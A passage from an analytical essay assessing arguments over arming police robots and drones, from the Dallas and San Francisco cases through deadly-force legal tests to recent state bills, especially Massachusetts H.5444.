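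But the law sets a demanding test, and the city made little effort to meet it. To show that there was no reasonable alternative, the police would have had to describe a situation in which a robot with a bomb could save lives and a rifle, gas or waiting longer could not. They offered no such scenario beyond the famous massacres. Scott's "last resort" doesn't meet the test either, because officers from the same department would decide when they had reached it. On the evidence put before the board, Atherton was right to oppose the clause, but his claim that the need doesn't exist goes further than that evidence.

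Atherton also described the vote as part of a history of military tools passing to the police. That history is weak evidence that a particular tool is dangerous, and it doesn't fit San Francisco closely. The police inventory lists a purchase cost for six of the seven robot models, which suggests that the city bought most of its robots rather than getting them as war surplus. A department can also copy a military tactic without receiving any military equipment.

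Finally, Atherton warned that permission to arm a bomb-disposal robot would set a precedent for arming other machines, "like inexpensive quadcopter drones". He argued that this would put more distance between police and suspects without leading to more arrests or calmer outcomes. A department can buy many small drones and fly them every day, but it will not often send out its few costly robots.

San Francisco has since shown how quickly that can happen. Axios' *How San Francisco police use AI-powered drones* (2025) reports that the city's police began flying drones after voters approved a measure in March 2024, and accepted a $9.4 million donation the next year to expand the programme. The department sent out drones about 1,122 times in the first eight months of 2025. By January 2026 it reported having 98 drones, and it owned no armed aircraft.

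The permission Atherton was worried about never took effect, so this doesn't refute him, but it does confirm that police would have plenty of cheap machines to arm if the rules allowed it. In California they would need another vote first, because AB 481 lists weaponised aircraft separately. That protection is imperfect. AFSC accused the San Francisco police of acquiring their first drones without the approval the law requires, and the board did not approve a drone policy until September 2024.

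Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, was less worried about precedent. He told KQED that companies had once rushed to add facial recognition to police body cameras, but departments didn't want it because their communities objected. He thought departments might reject armed robots for the same reason. San Francisco partly supports his view, but its police did want the power and gave it up because the public found out in time.

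### Does the 2022 article fit with the 2016 one?

In 2016 Atherton asked whether Dallas had set a precedent and left the question open. In 2022 his headline stated that armed police robots "will be a threat to public safety". The change is partly explained by the difference between the two cases. Dallas police had made a single decision in an emergency, which other departments might or might not copy. San Francisco was proposing written permission for future emergencies, so he no longer had to guess whether a police department would want to repeat the tactic.

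In 2016 Atherton had seen the bomb as the danger and the robot as just the means of delivery. By 2022 he thought arming the robot was itself harmful, because it would spoil a useful machine and make it easier to arm others. He was still concerned about explosives, and the later article mentions that flash-bang grenades can start fires, including one in Albuquerque in July 2022 that killed a teenager.

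The 2016 and 2022 arguments both count against a robot carrying a bomb, which is what San Francisco had in mind. The blast endangers people nearby, and using a robot to deliver it puts the robot's other work at risk. The arguments lead to different conclusions if the robot has a gun. Under the 2016 reasoning, a robot that fires a single aimed bullet should be less worrying than one that sets off a pound of plastic explosive, and perhaps no worse than a police marksman. But the 2022 objections would still apply, because the robot would frighten people away from negotiation and set a precedent for drones.

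Atherton did not discuss this case in either article. The best connection between the two is a worry he raised in his 2021 podcast interview, that people use violence more readily when a machine lowers the risk to their own side. That worry applies to both bombs and guns, and it would justify treating the robot as part of the danger. But the 2022 article covers it in only half a sentence, on the distance between police and suspects, and gives more space to the pizza and the two massacres.

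## Should force delivered by a machine have its own rule, and what has happened since?

American police may generally use lethal force only against someone who threatens death or serious injury. Atherton's worry about distance raises the question of whether that test is enough when the officer using force is out of danger and watching a screen.

### One test for rifles and robots

Eugene Volokh, a law professor, thinks the ordinary test for deadly force is enough. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Robots Don't Kill People (at Least Not Yet)*, written while San Francisco was considering its policy, he argued that police may try to kill someone if they have good reason to believe that the person is an imminent threat to other people's lives and that they cannot end the threat without killing him. He saw no difference between using a rifle and using a robot carrying a bomb, because a human decides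 in both cases. He disliked headlines about robots with a licence to kill, since any licence would belong to the police. He thought a robot that made its own decisions might call for new thinking, but San Francisco wasn't proposing one.

Volokh also doubted that a robot would dull an officer's reluctance to kill. Rifles also kill at a distance, and the officer controlling the robot would know they were using deadly force and often have more time to think than in an ordinary police shooting. The comparison with rifles is a good answer to the complaint about killing through a video screen, because a police marksman behind cover is also fairly safe and far from the target, and few people think marksmen need a separate law.

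Scherer (2016), in *On Robot-delivered Bombs*, reached the same legal conclusion a few days after the Dallas killing. He thought a robot's operator was as answerable for a bomb as someone who had placed it by hand, and that police departments should have one policy on lethal force for both. He added that an officer who is in danger, or only believes he is, can panic and shoot needlessly, while an officer in a control room does not fear for his own life. He suggested that such panic may have led to the shooting of Philando Castile, one of the two men whose deaths the Dallas marchers were protesting.

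This is a real advantage, but mostly in cases where police are unlikely to have a robot at hand. Officers tend to panic in sudden, close-range encounters, when nobody has time to fetch one. Police use robots in long sieges, when most of the officers have already found cover. To prevent shootings like Castile's, they would have to send machines to traffic stops, the routine use that worries many critics.

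### The case for a ban

Scherer also took the opposite risk seriously. He cited a 2014 report on US drone policy in which the Stimson Center, a think tank, warned that drones might tempt the United States to attack targets it would not have considered worth risking a pilot. He feared that police would likewise be tempted to use robots in situations less exceptional than Dallas.

Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), went further and wanted a law against robots using any force on people, even nudging them. Bomb-disposal robots could continue their usual work. In *It’s Simply Too Dangerous to Arm Robots*, Stanley (2022) argued that if force carries no risk for the operator, police will inevitably overuse it and will sometimes hit the wrong people. The robot's radio link might also fail or be hacked.

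The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) takes the same position, whether a person or a computer controls the machine and whether it fires bullets or tear gas. Its reason is mission creep, the tendency of police to find new uses for a technology once they have it.

"Inevitably" is too strong. American police have owned bomb-disposal robots for decades and are known to have killed one person with them. The Stimson report was about a military campaign abroad, and even there it said only that drones "may" have this effect. Stanley's better argument is about enforcement. He wrote that more than 98 per cent of police shootings since 2013 had led to no criminal charges against the officer. Many of those shootings were presumably lawful, so the figure doesn't measure how often police break the rule. But it does show that criminal courts seldom examine an officer's judgement, and Volokh's position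 relies heavily on that judgement being sound.

Atherton is closer to Stanley than to Volokh because he worries that violence becomes easier when one side takes less risk. But he claims less than Stanley does. His articles on Dallas and San Francisco don't propose a separate legal test for robots or a ban on all force by machine. He doesn't object to bomb squads owning robots, and he doesn't treat a remote-controlled robot as an autonomous weapon. He also doesn't answer Scherer's point that a safe officer has less reason to shoot.

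### A cornered gunman

Suppose a gunman has run into an empty building and shut himself in a back room. He is still armed, but he has no hostages, nobody is within his reach, and the officers outside are behind solid cover.

Under Volokh's test, the police may not kill him with either the bomb or the rifle. He is dangerous, but he isn't an imminent danger to anyone, and killing him isn't necessary because the officers can wait. The robot weakens the case for killing him, since it can look into the room or bring him a phone without an officer going near. A ban like Stanley's would also forbid using the bomb, but the police could still send in the robot to look around if the city had approved that use and officers had a legal right to enter.

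Both rules protect this man if the police judge the situation correctly, but they differ if the police get it wrong. If officers with only rifles mistakenly believe he is about to burst out shooting, they can't kill him through the wall without exposing themselves, so they will probably stay put and find out that they were mistaken. A robot, as Volokh noted, isn't "stymied by corners or walls". If it has a bomb, the officers can act on their mistake at no risk to themselves, and any review comes after the man is dead. Volokh's rule is the same for both weapons, but the robot gives police many more chances to misapply it.

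If the gunman starts firing through the walls at officers who can't retreat, which is roughly what the Dallas police described, Volokh's test allows the bomb. A ban would force the officers to rely on rifles or gas, and one of them may die as a result. Stanley called such examples "movie-plot scenarios" and said they were a tiny fraction of the situations in which police use force. He is right that they are rare, but Dallas, which he mentions in the same article, was a real case.

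A ban would therefore have a small downside. Its benefit depends on whether police who were allowed to arm robots would come to use them when the justification was much weaker than in Dallas. Nobody has good evidence on this, because hardly any American police have had standing permission to use armed robots. Some may eventually come from North Dakota. Its 2025 law comes close to Volokh's view for ground robots, since it allows lethal force by remote control in an emergency if an officer on the spot could lawfully use it.

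### Taser drones and the robot makers' pledge

Atherton predicted more specifically in 2022 that arming bomb-disposal robots would set a precedent for arming cheap drones. Companies were already trying to sell armed drones by then. In a post about North Dakota's 2015 drone law, the ACLU of Massachusetts described a South African company that was promoting a drone, armed with guns that fired plastic munitions, to mining companies facing strikes.

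The best-known American attempt also came before San Francisco's vote. In June 2022, soon after the school shooting in Uvalde, Axon, which makes the Taser, announced plans for a Taser-armed drone, presenting it as a way to stop school shootings. Nine members of its ethics board resigned, and Axon paused the project. Atherton was right to expect interest in arming small drones. But Axon based its case on school shootings rather than on bomb-disposal robots, and public opposition was enough to stop the project, at least for a time.

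Later in 2022, six robot makers published an open letter promising not to weaponise their machines. *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mintz, names them as Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. Several make walking robots, including Boston Dynamics, whose Spot is the best-known robot dog.

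The pledge is voluntary and binds only the companies that signed it. Remotec, which made the Dallas robot, did not sign, and neither did Ghost Robotics, which, according to Stanley, had built a robot dog with a rifle and was marketing it to the military. A manufacturer's promise also can't stop a customer from improvising, as the Dallas police did. Boston Dynamics says it will revoke the licence of any customer who arms its robots. That may deter a department that wants to keep using them, but it would hardly matter in an emergency like Dallas.

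### Skydio and the school drones

Skydio, one of the biggest suppliers of drones to American police, has moved away from promises of this kind. In June 2026 EFF reported that a podcast interview had raised the public belief that Skydio restricted military customers from arming its drones. Adam Bry, the company's chief executive, replied that Skydio had "gotten some things wrong" by leading people to believe it would prevent this. He called it "ultimately misguided" for people in a Silicon Valley office to ban uses that seemed bad to them.

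EFF concluded that Skydio would not restrict what any of its customers did with their drones. Bry's answer was about the military, but if a company shouldn't second-guess an army, it is hard to see why it would second-guess a police department. Bry's answer fits Atherton's general account of military tools passing to the police better than it fits Atherton's warning about precedent, because EFF reported no police force arming a Skydio drone and Bry wasn't responding to anything police had done with ground robots.

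Another company, Campus Guardian Angel, has since revived the idea of the school drone. Its drones would swarm around a school shooter, distract him, crash into him and shoot irritants at him. EFF reported that the company would run pilot programmes in schools in Georgia and Florida in autumn 2026. EFF published this before the school year began, so the pilots may not have started as planned.

EFF's objections are mostly practical. In its demonstrations, the company flies drones into stationary mannequins in controlled conditions, which is poor evidence of what would happen in a school full of running children. A shooter might fire at a small moving drone and hit people fleeing behind it. EFF also feared that school drones would make armed drones seem like a normal response to other policing problems.

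That last fear is close to Atherton's, but he expected police to begin with an expensive robot for rare emergencies and then move on to cheap drones. Here a private company began with drones, using weapons it does not intend to be lethal, and no police department had to arm a robot first. If Campus Guardian Angel succeeds, Atherton will have been right that small drones would be the next machines to be armed, but probably wrong about what would lead to it.

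North Dakota is a better test because its 2025 law changed the rules for robots and drones together. It allowed lethal ground robots in some emergencies but only less-lethal weapons on drones. Atherton's argument about precedent implies that the ban on lethal drones would then weaken, but so far it has held.

### Many more machines, few of them armed

Police now have far more machines than they did when Atherton wrote about San Francisco. Some departments run "drone as first responder" programmes, which send a drone to an emergency call, where it often arrives before the officers. An agency needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to run one, because the pilot can't see the aircraft. Lipton (2026) reported in *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* that more than 1,000 public safety agencies had received waivers by February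 2026. The FAA granted 976 waivers between 2018 and April 2025, when it sped up the process, and more than that in the following ten months. The agencies include fire and emergency services, and not all of them have started flying.

Robot dogs have spread too, on a smaller scale. By late 2025, more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada were using Spot. Neither this figure nor the number of waivers measures how many machines are armed. The 2023 legal paper *Regulating Police Robots* divides the work of police robots into first response, use of force, law enforcement and proactive policing. Almost all of the growth has been outside the use of force.

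Police departments tend to justify drones by pointing to armed suspects and serious accidents, but Lipton cited an analysis of the programme in Chula Vista, California, which found that many flights were for low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music. Drones increasingly fly themselves from launchpads on city buildings, so one operator can manage several at once. The growth of these fleets matters to Atherton's argument because, if a department armed one, its weapons would be present at thousands of minor calls, under the control of someone who might be watching other calls at the same time.

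Police have also used unarmed robots beyond their original purpose. Stanley pointed out that robot dogs are sold mainly for scouting and delivering food in hostage and barricade situations, yet Honolulu police used theirs to scout homeless encampments. Public opposition can reverse this expansion. It led New York's police to cut short a trial of a robot dog in 2021, although nobody had proposed to arm it.

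Matthew Guariglia of EFF told Governing that most police departments had no standards for what they may do with drones and robots.

### What EFF wants and what the law says

In June 2026 EFF argued that other cities should go further than San Francisco, which bans only deadly force by robots. EFF wants rules that bar both drones and ground robots from causing any bodily harm, including by using Tasers, pepper spray or rubber bullets, or by crashing into people. It also wants cities and states to stop buying armed machines.

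A ban this broad would close the gap that San Francisco left for explosive charges meant only to disorient someone. It would also stop police from using a robot to send tear gas or pepper spray into a room where a gunman was hiding, even if their next option was to shoot him. EFF's June article doesn't address that trade-off. The mobile home fire in Tennessee is a reason for caution about gas, but the man inside got out alive, and he might not have if police had used a bomb.

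On 30 November EFF turned to the drafting of state and local laws with *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026). Guariglia wrote that lawmakers and residents across the country were realising that no laws protected them from police using armed drones and robots. This is wrong as a description of the whole country. North Dakota bans lethal weapons on police drones, and the federal FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 forbids anyone to fly a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without FAA authorisation. But the federal rule doesn't apply to ground robots, and the FAA can make exceptions, so Guariglia is right that the protection is patchy.

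In 2024, two years after San Francisco gave up the idea of lethal robots, California nearly enacted a broader law. Both chambers of its legislature passed Assembly Bill 2681 unanimously, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to Mintz, Newsom thought the bill would restrict useful police work with robots and limit officers' ability to use robotic force in some circumstances.

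Proposed bans on weaponizing robots in other states differ on whether they would cover the police. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* contrasted New York's proposal with one in Montana that would also have applied to local police.

Massachusetts has gone furthest towards a general ban. On 20 May 2026 its House of Representatives voted 155 to 1 for a bill that would criminalise making, selling, owning or operating an armed robot or drone, with a sentence of at least 18 months. Legislators had filed similar bills in every session since 2017, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette. Boston Dynamics testified in favour of the Senate's version, since it has already promised not to arm its robots and would like its competitors to be under the same rule.

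The bill has not become law, as far as the legislative record shows. The last action listed in LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) is the bill's referral to the Senate's budget committee on 21 May, and the formal session was due to end on 31 July.

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* would let police use an armed robot to deal with explosives, to destroy property when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and for related training and testing. It has no exception for using a weapon against a person. The Gazette reported that police could still use armed robots for bomb disposal or "imminent threats", which could suggest that the bill would permit another killing like the one in Dallas, but the exception for imminent threats covers only destroying property. The bill's definition of a weapon includes chemical irritants and projectiles as well as firearms and explosives,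 so it would also stop a private company from flying drones that shoot irritants in Massachusetts schools, unless the attorney general granted a waiver.

The weak point of the Massachusetts bill is its exception for property. Police in Dixmont, Maine, meant their explosive charge only for a wall, but the house fell on Michael Grendell. If the bill passed as written, Massachusetts police could send a robot to do the same thing, as long as someone's life was in imminent danger and they said the wall was their target.
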